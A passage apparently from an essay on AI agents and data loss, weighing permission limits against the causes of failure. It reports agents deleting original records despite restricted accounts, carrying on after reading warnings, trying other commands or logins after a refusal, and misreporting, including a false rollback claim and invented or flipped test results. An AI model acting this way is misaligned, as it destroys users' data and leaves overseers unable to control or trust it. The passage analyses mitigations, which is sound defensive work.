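The objection is weaker once the obvious limits are in place, because what helps with the remaining risk depends on the cause. A useful agent must be able to change something, and no permission system can always separate the changes its user wants from those the user doesn't. In the database study, the restricted accounts still allowed agents to delete original records. If the agent lacked a fact, a clear warning should protect the data, but it would do little in cases like the 42 sessions in which the models read a warning and carried on.

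The cause also affects how strong a limit needs to be. A filter that blocks one dangerous command may be enough for an agent that has made a slip, but it may fail against an agent that responds to a refusal by trying another command or login, even if that agent is only trying to finish its task. PocketOS would have needed to remove the token as well as forbid the deletion.

Access limits also don't prevent misreporting. Replit's new databases would not have corrected the false claim about rollback, and searching the documentation would not stop an agent from inventing test results. If the agent received a failing result and reported a pass, the fix is to change the model's training or to add software that bypasses the agent and shows the user the real result. Replit can build that software, but only the company that makes the model can change its training, and it would need to know that the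 problem was in the model.
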